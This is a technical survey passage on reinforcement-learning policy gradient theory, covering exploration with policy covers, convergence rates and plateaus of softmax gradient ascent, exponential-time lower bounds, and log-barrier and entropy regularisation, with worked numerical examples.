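3. It trains a new policy on reward plus bonus, with starts drawn from the cover. To produce such a start, it runs one of the earlier policies from the initial state and stops after a random number of steps.
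4. It adds the new policy to the cover and repeats.

On the chain, an early policy covers the first few states. The bonus then rewards visiting the next state, and a later policy starts near the last covered state and reaches further along the chain. Keeping the old policies matters because a single policy trained on bonuses tends to forget how to reach a region once the bonus there has run out, which Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues call catastrophic forgetting.

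PC-PG provably finds, with high probability, a policy within ε of optimal using a number of samples polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, the effective horizon and 1/ε. This guarantee makes no assumption about the coverage of the start state, but it does assume that the agent can return to the initial state at any time, which is much easier to arrange than restarting from any chosen state. The algorithm has to store a growing collection of policies, and unlike model-based explorers, it gathers fresh data instead of reusing old data.

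*Curious Explorer* (Miani, Parton and Romito, 2021) takes a similar approach but separates exploration from the task. Starting from the available ρ, the method rewards visits to rarely visited states and trains a sequence of increasingly exploratory policies. It then builds a restart distribution μ from the states these policies visit, and an ordinary algorithm such as REINFORCE can learn the task from μ. The paper bounds how often an optimal policy can visit the states that the exploratory policies left poorly covered. Combining this bound with a convergence theorem that assumes coverage gives a sample-complexity guarantee for REINFORCE without that assumption.

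Neither method needs to cover every state. If no policy can reach a state often, an optimal policy spends little time there, so errors there have little effect on the return. Both methods need extra interaction to get the guarantee, because the agent uses part of its experience travelling to states that may turn out to be worthless.

### Random actions and the exploration of states

Practitioners often try to get exploration by keeping the policy random, for instance with an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability over the actions. This doesn't work on the chain, because the most random policy takes the forward action with probability ¼ and has about the same 10⁻²⁸⁶ chance per attempt of reaching the end from state 0. Mei and colleagues prove that entropy can speed up optimisation, but they also point out that the randomness it encourages takes no account of what the agent is still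 uncertain about.

A policy can also explore states well without any randomness. Always stepping forward visits every state of the chain in 601 steps. A bonus for rarely visited states can produce such a policy because it rewards a whole sequence of actions that leads somewhere new. An entropy bonus instead rewards variety at each step, so most of the steps can cancel out.

Varying the starting states does not keep the policy's actions random. With a softmax policy, plain gradient ascent can take exponentially long even when starting states are drawn uniformly, if the probability of an optimal action becomes very small during training.

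## Gradient ascent on a softmax policy: why it converges and how fast

Because gradient domination fails for softmax policies, a convergence proof has to follow the path that gradient ascent takes. Agarwal and colleagues were the first to prove convergence this way, but without a rate. Mei and colleagues then used that result to derive a rate.

### Why the policy cannot settle on a worse action

Agarwal and colleagues assume exact gradients, a training start distribution μ that gives weight to every state, and a step size η of at most (1−γ)³/8. They prove that the value of every state then converges to its optimum. The proof is by contradiction:

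1. No state's value ever falls. If we hold the current advantages fixed, the update in a state is a small gradient step on their average under that state's action probabilities. The average is zero before the step, and a small enough step cannot lower it. By the performance difference lemma, no state's value goes down.
2. Values cannot exceed 1/(1−γ), so every V(s) and Q(s,a) has a limit. If no action's limiting Q is above the limiting V of its state, policy iteration has nothing to improve and the limit is optimal. Suppose instead that some action b in state s has a limiting Q above V(s).
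3. The probability of b goes to zero. The gradient goes to zero, and its component for b is 1/(1−γ) × d(s) × π(b|s) × A(s,b). The visitation share d(s) is at least (1−γ)μ(s), which is positive, and A(s,b) eventually stays above a positive constant, so π(b|s) must vanish. The probability of every action with a limiting Q below V(s) vanishes for the same reason.
4. The logit of b nevertheless keeps rising, because its advantage is positive. Its probability can vanish only if the logits of some rivals, whose limiting Q equals V(s), grow without bound. Take the rivals that always stay more likely than b. Their logits add up to a sum that must go to infinity.
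5. The advantages in s average to zero under the policy, and b contributes a positive amount to that average. Every action outside this group of rivals either contributes a positive amount too or eventually contributes very little compared with b. So the rivals' total contribution must be negative. But that total is proportional to the sum of their gradient components, so the sum of their logits eventually falls, which contradicts step 4.

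The proof needs full support in step 3. It shows that the policy eventually leaves every bad region, but not how long this takes. Agarwal and colleagues conjectured that the convergence rate is exponentially slow in some quantities, such as the number of states.

### An inequality that depends on the policy

Mei and colleagues begin with a bandit. Let v be the expected reward of the current policy and δ the error, meaning the best arm's reward minus v. The update is

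θ(a) ← θ(a) + η × π(a) × (r(a) − v),

where r(a) is the reward of arm a. The gradient component for the best arm is its probability times δ, and a vector is at least as long as any one of its components. Therefore

length of the gradient ≥ (probability of the best arm) × δ.

Mei and colleagues call this a non-uniform Łojasiewicz inequality. It is gradient domination with an extra factor, the probability of the best arm, and any such inequality for softmax policies must include that factor.

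The inequality gives a rate if the best arm's probability never falls below some c > 0. With rewards between 0 and 1, the slope of v changes slowly enough that an update with η = 2/5 raises v by at least a fifth of the squared gradient length, which is at least c²δ²/5. So 1/δ grows by at least c²/5 per update, and after t updates

δ ≤ 5/(c²t).

(The theorem in the paper is printed without the 5, but the lemma behind it has the 5.)

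### Why c is above zero

Consider the policies for which the best arm has the largest gradient component of all arms. Its logit then rises at least as fast as any other, so its probability cannot fall. Mei and colleagues also show that gradient ascent never leaves this region. A policy is in it if, for every other arm a,

r(best) − r(a) ≥ (1 − π(best)/π(a)) × (r(best) − v).

An update from inside the region raises v and does not lower π(best)/π(a), so the right-hand side shrinks or stays negative while the left-hand side is constant.

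Agarwal and colleagues proved that the best arm's probability goes to 1, so gradient ascent enters the region after finitely many updates. Every softmax probability before that point is positive, and the smallest of finitely many positive numbers is positive, so c > 0.

The rate therefore depends on the earlier theorem, and the argument does not give a formula for c. But the policy is already in the region whenever the best arm is at least as likely as every other arm. If training starts from the uniform policy over K arms, c is 1/K and the bound becomes 5K²/t.

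### The theorem for MDPs

In an MDP, the factor is the smallest probability of an optimal action in any state, and it applies together with the visitation ratio from gradient domination:

length of ∇V(μ) ≥ (min over s of π(a\*(s)|s)) / (√|S| × max over s of d\*(s)/d(s)) × (V\*(ρ) − V(ρ)).

Here a\*(s) is the optimal action in state s. The proof keeps only the gradient components for the optimal actions and applies the performance difference lemma to them. The factor √|S| comes from bounding their sum by the length of the vector they form.

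Let c now be the optimal-action probability, the smallest value of π(a\*(s)|s) over all states and updates. If μ(s) > 0 for every state s, c is again positive. The argument is like the one for bandits, except that the Q-values must first come close enough to their optimal values for a\*(s) to have the highest Q. Before that, the update may lower the optimal action's probability, as it does in the left state of the two-state example under the coin-flip policy. Mei and colleagues' proof for MDPs assumes a single optimal action in each state.

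With η = (1−γ)³/8, the error after t updates is then at most

16 × |S| × M² / (c² × (1−γ)⁶ × t × min over s of μ(s)),

where M is the mismatch coefficient for an optimal policy that also starts from μ. Smoothness contributes three of the six powers of 1/(1−γ), and the bound d(s) ≥ (1−γ)μ(s) contributes two. The last power, and the division by the smallest μ(s), come from converting an error measured under μ into one measured under an arbitrary ρ.

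In the two-state example with γ = 0.9 and equal starts, M is 1.9 and the bound is about 2.3 × 10⁸/(c²t). Starting from the coin flip, c is at most ½, so the theorem needs at least nine billion updates to guarantee an error of 0.1. The bound still improves on the original one for projected gradient ascent, because it holds for the latest policy and shrinks as 1/t instead of 1/√t. But it contains the factor 1/c², which nobody can evaluate without following the run, and c can be far smaller in MDPs than in the bandit below.

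### A bandit with a long plateau

Mei and colleagues show what c means in practice with three arms that pay 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, exact gradients and η = 2/5. They compare two starting policies that both put 94% on the worst arm:

- From (0.05, 0.01, 0.94), the policy is close to optimal after 100 updates.
- From (0.01, 0.05, 0.94), it moves to the second-best arm and needs more than 7,000 updates to get away from it.

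For small steps, the path can be calculated almost exactly by hand, because exp(−θ(a)) changes at a rate proportional to v − r(a), with the same factor for every arm. The figures below come from that calculation and agree with the paper's experiment.

| | Start (0.05, 0.01, 0.94) | Start (0.01, 0.05, 0.94) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest probability of the best arm (c) | 0.05 | 0.0038 |
| Updates until the best arm has probability ½ | about 35 | about 7,600 |
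| Updates until the error is 0.001 | about 1,400 | about 9,100 |
| Updates that the bound 5/(c²t) requires for an error of 0.001 | 2 million | 350 million |

The update rule explains the plateau. At the slow start the expected reward is 0.149, so the best and second-best arms have large advantages of 0.851 and 0.751. But the update multiplies each advantage by the arm's probability. The second-best arm has a lower reward but a higher probability, so its logit rises by 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.751 = 0.015, while the best arm's rises by only 0.4 × 0.01 × 0.851 = 0.0034.

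At first the best arm's probability also grows, to about 0.03 after 40 updates, because probability is moving away from the worst arm. Then the second-best arm's probability rises to about 0.98 after 200 updates. By then the expected reward is close to 0.9, so the best arm's advantage is only about 0.1, and the best arm's probability is below 0.01 and falling.

The best arm's probability keeps falling while the worst arm is likely enough to keep the average reward below 0.9, because the second-best arm then has a positive advantage too. Mei and colleagues prove that with three arms, the best arm can gain probability only once it is at least (r₂ − r₃)/(2(r₁ − r₂)) times as likely as the worst, where r₁ > r₂ > r₃ are the rewards. Here that threshold is 4, and the policy reaches it after about 2,000 updates. By then the best arm's probability is 0.0038, and each update raises its logit by 0.4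 × 0.0038 × 0.1, or about 0.00015.

Recovery is slow because the gradient for the best arm's logit is proportional to that arm's probability p, and a change in the logit changes p in proportion to p again. With only two arms left, whose rewards differ by Δ, p grows by about 2ηΔp² per update. Reaching ½ therefore takes about 1/(2ηΔp) updates, so halving either p or Δ doubles the wait. For p = 0.0038 the formula gives 3,300 updates. The actual wait is about 5,600, because the worst arm's remaining probability continues to favor the second-best arm for a while.

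The expected reward stays flat at 0.9 for thousands of updates, 0.1 below the optimum, so someone who watched only the learning curve would probably conclude that training had finished. At the 2,000th update, the gradient's length is about 0.0009. Near the optimum, a gradient of that length would mean an error below 0.001 instead of the actual 0.1.

### The last stage of training

Once the best arm has nearly all the probability, progress is quick and predictable. For each worse arm a, let Δ(a) be the gap between its reward and the best arm's, and let y(a) = π(a)Δ(a) be its contribution to the error, so that δ = Σₐ y(a).

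An update lowers the logit of arm a by about η × y(a) and raises that of the best arm by about η × δ. The share y(a) therefore shrinks by a fraction η(y(a) + δ) per update. Larger shares shrink faster, so over time all K−1 of them become equal. Each is then δ/(K−1), and the error obeys

change in δ per update ≈ −η × K/(K−1) × δ²,

whose solution for large t is

δ ≈ (K−1)/(ηKt).

The reward gaps cancel. Each suboptimal arm keeps probability in inverse proportion to its gap, so all of them contribute equally to the shortfall in expected reward.

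With three arms and η = 2/5, the late error is about 1.7/t, while the bound for a uniform start is 45/t. With 100 arms the late error is about 2.5/t and the bound is 50,000/t. The bound is much larger because its proof uses the best arm's worst-case probability, 1/K, at every update, although that probability is soon close to 1.

Better analysis cannot improve the 1/t rate, however. Mei and colleagues prove that the gradient's length is at most √2 × δ/Δ, where Δ is now the gap between the best two arms, so the steps shrink as the error does. With step sizes of at most 1, the error is at least Δ²/(6t) once t is large enough. For the three arms above, that is 0.0017/t. The corresponding lower bound for MDPs is (1−γ)⁵ × (Δ\*)²/(12t), where Δ\* is the smallest gap, over all states, between the Q-values of the optimal action and any other action under the optimal policy. The actual coefficient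 of 1/t late in training also depends, in an MDP, on how often the policy visits each state.

For a practitioner, plateaus are a bigger problem than the 1/t rate. In the three-armed example, the plateau lasts 7,600 updates, and reducing the error from 0.05 to 0.001 afterwards takes about 1,500 more. The same theorem covers both phases, but only its factor 1/c² indicates that a plateau may occur.

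### Larger step sizes

The proofs above need a small step size because they rely on smoothness. At γ = 0.9, the theorem for MDPs allows a step size of only 0.000125. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* proves an upper bound of order 1/t for every constant step size, again assuming μ(s) > 0 in every state.

Even a large step does not lower the value. The update multiplies π(a|s) by exp(k × π(a|s) × A(s,a)) and renormalises, where k = η × d(s)/(1−γ). Whatever the size of k, this gives more weight to actions with a positive advantage and less to those with a negative advantage. The average of the old advantages under the new policy is therefore never negative, so by the performance difference lemma no state's value falls. The paper derives a rate from this by bounding the improvement in each state from below in terms of the largest absolute value of π(a|s) × A(s,a).

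It also proves that gradient ascent with a constant step size converges no faster than sublinearly, meaning that the error does not shrink geometrically. A step size that adapts to the current policy does achieve geometric convergence.

A larger constant step does not reliably shorten the plateau, because it also moves the policy further toward the wrong arm. From the slow start in the three-armed bandit, a step size of 40 reduces the best arm's probability to 0.0001 in two updates, and recovery takes about 1,300 more. The step is 100 times as large, but the wait is only six times shorter. With a step size of 400, the first update reduces the best arm's probability to about 2 × 10⁻⁶, and the wait rises again to about 6,900 updates. With a step size of 1,000, the wait is about 10¹¹ updates, although the convergence theorem still applies.

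## How running time grows with the discount factor and the number of states

The bounds for projected gradient ascent and softmax gradient ascent both contain the number of states and the factor 1/(1−γ)⁶, which is 10¹² at γ = 0.99. A factor this large could mean that learning is slow, or only that the proof is loose. In the worst case, the number of iterations softmax gradient ascent needs grows faster than any power of the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ).

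### The projected-gradient bound in numbers

Suppose an MDP has 100 states, 4 actions and a mismatch coefficient D of 10, and we accept an error ε of 1% of the largest possible value, 1/(1−γ). Agarwal and colleagues' bound is 64γ × |S| × |A| × D²/((1−γ)⁶ε²). Xiao's later bound is of order 1/ε, but Cen and Chi give it without its constant.

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted error ε | 0.1 | 1 |
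| Step size in the theorem | 0.00014 | 0.00000013 |
| Updates, original bound | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| Updates, Xiao's bound without its constant | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Iterations of policy iteration | 44 | 459 |

At a million updates per second, 2.3 × 10¹⁴ updates take seven years and 2.5 × 10¹⁸ take 80,000 years. Policy iteration requires the same knowledge of the MDP, but each iteration multiplies the largest error by at most γ. The last row is calculated from this bound.

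A horizon ten times as long multiplies the original bound by about 11,000. The growth is close to the fourth power of the horizon instead of the sixth because the bound divides by the square of the accepted error, which also grows with the horizon.

### Where the powers of 1/(1−γ) come from

Of the six powers in the bound, one comes from the range of possible values, two from gradient domination and three from smoothness.

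The two bounds from gradient domination use the inequality d(s) ≥ (1−γ)μ(s). The inequality is exact for a state that the policy visits only when an episode begins there, but if the policy keeps returning to the state, the right-hand side is much smaller than d(s).

The three factors of 1/(1−γ) from smoothness arise because changes at different steps combine. A different action at one step changes which states come next, a different action at a later step changes them again, and both affect every reward after that. The two action changes and the reward can each happen at any time, so there are three discounted sums over time, and each contributes one factor.

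For softmax policies, Mei and colleagues bound the second derivative of the value, along any direction of unit length in the logits, by the sum of four terms:

- 8γ²/(1−γ)³ for changes in the transitions at two different steps
- 6γ/(1−γ)² for the curvature of the transition probabilities at one step
- 4γ/(1−γ)² for a change in the transitions combined with a change in a later reward
- 3/(1−γ) for the curvature of the expected reward at one step

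The sum is (1+γ)(3+γ)/(1−γ)³, which is less than 8/(1−γ)³. The step size in the convergence theorem is the reciprocal of this bound, (1−γ)³/8, which falls from 0.000125 at γ = 0.9 to 0.000000125 at γ = 0.99.

Bounding the terms separately adds an unnecessary power of the horizon, 1/(1−γ), to the smoothness constant because it ignores how effects at different steps partly cancel. The second derivative of the expected reward at step t contains the square of a sum with t+1 terms, one for each action taken so far. Each term is the derivative of the log-probability of that action, and it averages to zero whatever happened before, so the cross terms also average to zero. The mean of the square therefore grows like t+1 instead of (t+1)². With rewards between 0 and 1, the second derivative of the expected reward at step t is at most (t+1)/2. Weighting by γ^t and summing gives a smoothness constant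 of 1/(2(1−γ)²). At γ = 0.9, this allows a step size of 0.02, which is 160 times as large as the one allowed by bounding the terms separately.

*Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* does not use smoothness. If each state has a single optimal action and the step size is at least (1−γ) divided by the smallest μ(s), the error after t updates is at most of order |A|/(c²(1−γ)³t), apart from a mismatch factor. The bound contains the number of actions instead of the number of states. It still contains the cube of the horizon and the optimal-action probability c, and none of these calculations shows how c depends on the horizon.

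### Why a large upper bound does not show that a method is slow

The proof of an upper bound assumes that the gradient changes as fast as smoothness allows, that the policy visits the important states as rarely as possible, and that the gradient domination inequality holds with no slack. These worst cases need not all occur in the same MDP.

In the two-state example, with both states equally likely at the start, γ = 0.9 and an accepted error of 0.1, the projected-gradient bound is 8 × 10¹⁰ updates. But the method needs only about 2,700 updates when it starts from the coin-flip policy and uses the theorem's step size of 0.00028.

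For the same reason, comparing the upper bounds of two algorithms does not show which is faster. Showing that a method is slow requires a lower bound, which is proved by following the method on a particular MDP. Mei and colleagues' lower bound for MDPs, (1−γ)⁵(Δ\*)²/(12t), describes the last stage of training and weakens as the horizon grows. With γ = 0.99 and a smallest gap Δ\* of 0.1, it rules out reaching a given error in one update only if that error is below about 10⁻¹³.

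### The lower bound for softmax gradient ascent

Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, proved a lower bound that does grow with the horizon. They assume exact gradients, equally likely starting states, an initial policy that chooses every action with equal probability, rewards between −1 and 1, and a step size η below (1−γ)²/5. Then there are positive constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ such that, for every γ between 0.96 and 1 and every number of states |S| of at least c₃/(1−γ)⁶, some MDP with at most three actions per state requires at least

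(c₁/η) × |S|^(2^(c₂/(1−γ)))

updates before the error, averaged over all states, falls to 0.07. The horizon appears in an exponent of an exponent.

Poor coverage is not the cause, because the mismatch coefficient is at most |S| with uniform starts. The problem is not hard to solve either. The optimal policy takes action a₁ in every state, and value iteration (which repeatedly updates each state's value from those of its successors) finds the exact optimal values in about twice as many sweeps as the chain has states.

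The core of the MDP is a chain of states numbered 1 to H, with H below 0.19/(1−γ). States 1 and 2 are easy. One action pays about 1, the other about −1, and both end the episode. Each higher state s offers three choices:

| Action | Immediate reward | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| a₀, stop | a little under ½ | the episode ends |
| a₁, continue | 0 | the agent moves to the entrance of state s−1 |
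| a₂, gamble | slightly less than for stopping | the episode ends, except that with a small probability p the agent moves to the entrance of state s−2 |

At the entrance to each state, the agent can either end the episode with a reward of about ½ or continue into the state. Continuing all the way down earns nearly 1, but until the policy has learned to act well further down, continuing is worse than stopping.

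The remaining states control how fast the policy learns in different parts of the chain. States 1 and 2 have many identical copies, so the policy visits each copy rarely and learns the right action there slowly. Li and colleagues also add many "booster" states that lead into the chain, so the policy visits the higher states much more often. It quickly learns to avoid continuing from those states, long before it learns the right actions in the lower ones.

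### Why each wait is the 1.5th power of an earlier one

With only two actions, stop and continue, the effect would be milder. If continuing is worse by Δ for T updates, its probability falls to about 1/(2ηΔT), where η now includes the state's visitation weight. If continuing then becomes better by the same Δ, the plateau calculation for bandits gives a recovery time of about another T updates, so each state would take about twice as long as the one before.

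The gamble makes the wait grow faster. Ignoring constants and powers of 1−γ, the logits in state s evolve as follows:

1. While state s−2 is still learning, stopping is the best action and continuing the worst. After T updates, the logit for continuing has fallen to about −½ log T.
2. Once state s−2 acts well, the small chance of reaching it makes gambling slightly better than stopping. Probability moves to the gamble, and the logit for stopping falls to nearly the level of the logit for continuing, about −½ log T.
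3. Gradient ascent keeps the sum of the logits in a state constant, here at zero. The logit for gambling must therefore be about log T.
4. The probability of continuing is then about exp(−½ log T − log T), or T^(−1.5). Recovery takes a time proportional to its inverse, T^1.5.

After a wait of 10,000 in these units, the probability of the optimal action is about one in a million.

Let t(s) be the number of updates until the value of state s passes a threshold of about ½. Li and colleagues prove that

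t(s) ≥ k × t(s−2)^1.5, where k is a constant times √η × (1−γ)².

Multiplying both sides by k² gives k²t(s) ≥ (k²t(s−2))^1.5, so each pair of states raises the same quantity to the power 1.5. They also prove that t(1) is at least a constant times |S|/η. With B = k²t(1), which is at least a constant times (1−γ)⁴|S|, the unrolled recursion for odd s is

t(s) ≥ t(1) × B^(1.5^((s−1)/2) − 1).

For B = 10 the growth is:

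| State | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum wait, relative to state 1 | 1 | 3.2 | 18 | 240 | 12,000 | 3.9 million | 25 billion |

The number of states determines the base B, and the effective horizon determines how many times the exponent grows. If B is below 1, the recursion gives no useful bound, which is one reason the theorem requires a large state space.

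Softmax gradient ascent still converges on this MDP at the rate 1/t, but the constant contains 1/c², so the lower bound implies that c can be doubly exponentially small.

### How far the theorem reaches

Li and colleagues leave the three constants unspecified and call explicit values uninformative. Their proof does restrict its parameters, however, and those restrictions together make c₃ at least about 6 × 10³⁷. The resulting requirements are:

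| γ | Longest chain | Exponent 1.5^k at the end of the chain | States that the proof requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 6 | 2.25 | about 10⁴⁷ |
| 0.99 | 18 | 26 | 6 × 10⁴⁹ |
| 0.999 | 189 | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 6 × 10⁵⁵ |

The proof uses an MDP with more states than any computer could store in a table. That many states are sufficient for the proof, but nobody has shown that they are necessary, so a more careful argument might establish the same growth for much smaller MDPs. The theorem rules out a general polynomial guarantee, but it gives no running time for an MDP of ordinary size.

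The error of 0.07 is an average, and many states have much larger errors. At least 36% of all states are boosters, and the proof shows that at least 90% of those stay more than 0.22 below their optimal values. The proof guarantees this only until about the first tenth of the chain has learned to act well. At γ = 0.999 the exponent at that point in the chain is about 38, far below the exponent for the last state. At γ = 0.99 a tenth of the chain is too short for the recursion to have started.

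An error of 0.07 is large here because the return of an episode is at most about 1. It is tiny relative to 1/(1−γ), the largest possible value, which is the scale used in the table for projected gradient ascent. At γ = 0.99, 1% of that value is 1, and the initial policy is already within 1 of optimal in every state of the hard MDP. A running time quoted for a relative error therefore depends on which value the error is relative to.

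The step-size condition covers every step size in the earlier smoothness-based theorems for softmax gradient ascent, but it excludes larger and adaptive steps. Drawing the starting state uniformly from |S| states divides each state's gradient by roughly |S|, which causes much of the initial wait of |S|/η. A practitioner might compensate with a larger step. Li and colleagues name adaptive step sizes as a possible remedy, but their analysis does not address them.

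The theorem is a worst-case result. Its MDP has rewards tuned so that stopping and gambling differ by about p/2, where p is below (1−γ)/2016. We cannot infer from the theorem how often such structures occur in practice or how long gradient ascent typically takes.

### Ways around the slowdown

*Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* uses an adaptive step size to achieve geometric convergence. The step size is inversely proportional to the smallest nonzero value, across states, of the largest |π(a|s)A(s,a)| over actions. The number of updates then scales with (1/c) × log(1/ε) instead of 1/(c²ε). This is a large improvement for a given c, but the bound is still enormous if c is tiny along the path this step size produces.

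Training the steps of an episode from last to first removes the dependence on c. Klein, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose a method that does this, dynamic policy gradient, in *Structure Matters*. The first round trains a policy for a one-step episode. Each later round adds a step at the beginning, trains a new policy for that step starting from uniform probabilities, and uses the stored policies from earlier rounds for the rest of the episode.

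Future values are thus fixed during each round, so every state becomes a bandit with fixed rewards. With exact gradients and small steps, starting from a uniform policy keeps the probability of the best action at 1/|A| or more. On the chain, the policy learns to stop in higher states in the early rounds, but the next round discards those logits. The correct behaviour spreads up the chain one state per round.

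If μ gives weight to every state and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the total number of updates is at most

48 × |A|² × N/((1−γ)³ε × min over s of μ(s)),

where N, roughly the number of rounds, is log(6/((1−γ)²ε))/log(1/γ), rounded up. For 100 equally likely starting states, 4 actions and the same accepted errors as before, this is 6 × 10¹⁰ updates at γ = 0.9 and 8 × 10¹³ at γ = 0.99. N is 83 and 1,095 respectively. The guarantee is polynomial, of order 1/(1−γ)⁴ up to a logarithm, but the algorithm must store a policy for every round. Klein and colleagues expect no advantage on simple problems where ordinary gradient ascent already does well.

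*Beyond Stationarity* (2023) makes a similar comparison for episodes with a fixed number of steps H. Training the policies for all steps at once gives a bound that grows like H⁵, with two powers from smoothness, two from the mismatch and one from keeping a separate copy of every state for each step. Training them one at a time, from the last step backwards, gives H³. The paper notes that these are only upper bounds, and that the constant c can be computed in advance only when the policies are trained one at a time.

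Switching to natural-gradient updates also helps. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that, with a suitable constant step size, the worst-case number of exact updates is of order H² × log|A|/ε, where H is the horizon, regardless of the number of states.

### Long horizons without discounting

The dependence on the horizon remains when γ = 1. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* replaces 1/(1−γ) with C, the largest expected number of steps before the agent permanently enters a set of zero-reward states. The maximum is over starting states and over policies that give every action at least some fixed probability. With rewards of size at most R, the smoothness constant is 2R × |A| × C²(C+1), which is again cubic in the horizon. The paper leaves open whether plain softmax gradient ascent converges in this setting.

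Policy iteration, which projected gradient ascent approaches as its step size grows, can also be slow without discounting. *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) constructs MDPs with N states, at most four actions per state and deterministic transitions, where the objective is long-run average reward. Starting from a particular policy, standard policy iteration takes exponentially many iterations in N before any state reaches its optimal average reward. The 459 iterations at γ = 0.99 are still sufficient, because that figure assumes discounting and allows an error of 1%.

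## Penalising policies that are nearly deterministic

One remedy for the plateaus of softmax gradient ascent is to change the objective so that policies with tiny action probabilities score worse. The two penalties with convergence proofs are the log barrier and the entropy bonus. Both speed up some part of training but also move the optimum.

### How hard each penalty pushes

The log barrier adds the following term to V(μ), where λ sets its strength:

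λ/(|S||A|) × Σ over s and a of log π(a|s).

The entropy of a policy in a state s is −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is 0 for a deterministic choice and log |A| for a uniform one. The entropy bonus adds this entropy, multiplied by a temperature τ, at every step of an episode and discounts it like a reward. An implementation only has to add −τ log π(a|s) to the reward of each action taken. The log barrier sums over all states, visited or not, so computing it requires a list of them.

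The table compares the penalties, measured relative to a uniform policy, and their derivatives with respect to the rarer action's logit, for one state with two actions and penalty strength 1.

| Probability of the rarer action | Log barrier: penalty | Entropy: penalty | Log barrier: push on the logit | Entropy: push on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.001 | 2.8 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.0069 |
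| 0.000001 | 6.2 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.000014 |

The entropy penalty never exceeds log 2, while the log-barrier penalty grows without limit as the probability p goes to zero. The gradients of the penalties matter more for optimisation than their sizes. As p goes to zero, the log barrier's gradient approaches a nonzero constant, while the entropy bonus's gradient shrinks like p × log(1/p), which is larger than the reward gradient only by a factor of log(1/p).

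### A polynomial bound from the log barrier

With the log barrier, the gradient component for an action is

1/(1−γ) × d(s) × π(a|s) × A(s,a) + λ/|S| × (1/|A| − π(a|s)).

Agarwal and colleagues prove that if the whole gradient has length at most λ/(2|S||A|), the policy's value is within 2λD/(1−γ) of optimal, where D is the mismatch coefficient. The proof has three steps:

1. Take an action with a positive advantage. The first term of its component is positive, so the second term alone is at most λ/(2|S||A|). Rearranging gives π(a|s) ≥ 1/(2|A|). Near a stationary point, no advantageous action can be rare.
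2. Solve the component for the advantage. Dividing by π(a|s) multiplies the gradient by at most 2|A|, which contributes at most λ/|S|, and the barrier contributes at most as much again. With d(s) ≥ (1−γ)μ(s), the advantage is at most 2λ/(μ(s)|S|).
3. Insert this into the performance difference lemma. The gap is at most 1/(1−γ) times the sum of d\*(s) × 2λ/(μ(s)|S|). Each ratio d\*(s)/μ(s) is at most D, and there are |S| of them.

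The argument looks at a single policy and never has to follow the path of training, so the optimal-action probability c does not appear. Setting λ = ε(1−γ)/(2D) makes the gap at most ε, and general theory for gradient ascent then bounds the number of updates. From a uniform start, the best of T policies is within ε of optimal once

T ≥ 320 × |S|² × |A|² × D²/((1−γ)⁶ε²).

For the earlier case of 100 states, 4 actions and D = 10, this bound is 5 × 10¹⁷ updates at γ = 0.9, about 2,200 times the bound for projected gradient ascent. It is useless as a forecast, but it matters because every factor is polynomial, whereas plain softmax gradient ascent can take doubly exponential time.

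Higher accuracy requires a smaller barrier strength λ, because the barrier keeps the probability of every action, including bad ones, above zero. In a bandit with K arms and a λ much smaller than the reward gaps, each inferior arm keeps a probability of about λ/K divided by its gap. Each therefore lowers the expected reward by about λ/K, whatever its gap, and the total loss is about λ(K−1)/K.

### A linear rate from the entropy bonus

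The first step of that proof fails for the entropy bonus because the bonus's gradient fades as an action becomes rare. Agarwal and colleagues left open whether the bonus allows a polynomial rate, and suspected that it might not. Mei and colleagues then proved that the error shrinks geometrically (linear convergence).

In a bandit, let g(a) = r(a) − τθ(a). The update changes θ(a) by η × π(a) times the difference between g(a) and its average under the policy. The logits stop changing when g is the same for every arm, which happens when π(a) is proportional to exp(r(a)/τ), the optimal policy for the altered objective.

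Let ζ be the vector of g-values minus their plain mean, so that ζ = 0 at the optimum. One update multiplies ζ by the matrix I − τη(diag(π) − ππᵀ). On vectors whose entries add up to zero, the matrix in brackets has no eigenvalue below the smallest action probability. For τη ≤ 1 this gives

length of the new ζ ≤ (1 − τη × min π(a)) × length of the old ζ.

The contraction would stall if the smallest probability went to zero. It cannot, because ζ never grows, so the differences between logits stay within a fixed distance of their optimal values. If p_min is the smallest probability of any action during training, the error in the altered objective after t updates is at most

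2K(τb + 1)²/τ × exp(−2τη × p_min × (t−1)),

where b is the largest initial logit in absolute value. Mei and colleagues give an explicit lower bound on p_min:

p_min ≥ (1/K) × exp(−1/τ − 4(b + 1/τ)√K).

With two arms, a uniform start and τ = 0.1, this bound is 6 × 10⁻³⁰. If the arms have rewards of 1 and 0.9, the true value is 0.27. The proof establishes the shape of the convergence curve but doesn't give a useful estimate of how long convergence takes.

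In an MDP, the gradient keeps its usual form, with a "soft" advantage that counts the bonuses as rewards. Suppose μ(s) > 0 in every state and the step size is (1−γ)³/(8 + τ(4 + 8 log |A|)). The error in the altered objective again shrinks geometrically. Combining the paper's gradient inequality with smoothness shows that each update removes at least the following fraction of it:

τ × (1−γ)⁴ × min μ(s) × p_min² / (|S| × D′ × (8 + τ(4 + 8 log |A|))),

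where D′ is the mismatch coefficient for the altered optimum when it starts from μ.

The factor p_min² weakens the guarantee the most. Because the policy converges to the altered optimum, p_min is no larger than the smallest action probability at that optimum, which is roughly exp(−gap/τ) for the largest gap between Q-values. Those gaps can be as large as the effective horizon. In the two-state example with equal starts and τ = 0.1, the altered optimum leaves the right state with probability 6 × 10⁻⁹, and the guaranteed fraction is at most 5 × 10⁻²⁴ per update. The theorem therefore shows how the error depends on t, but it gives no bound that is polynomial in 1/τ and the horizon.

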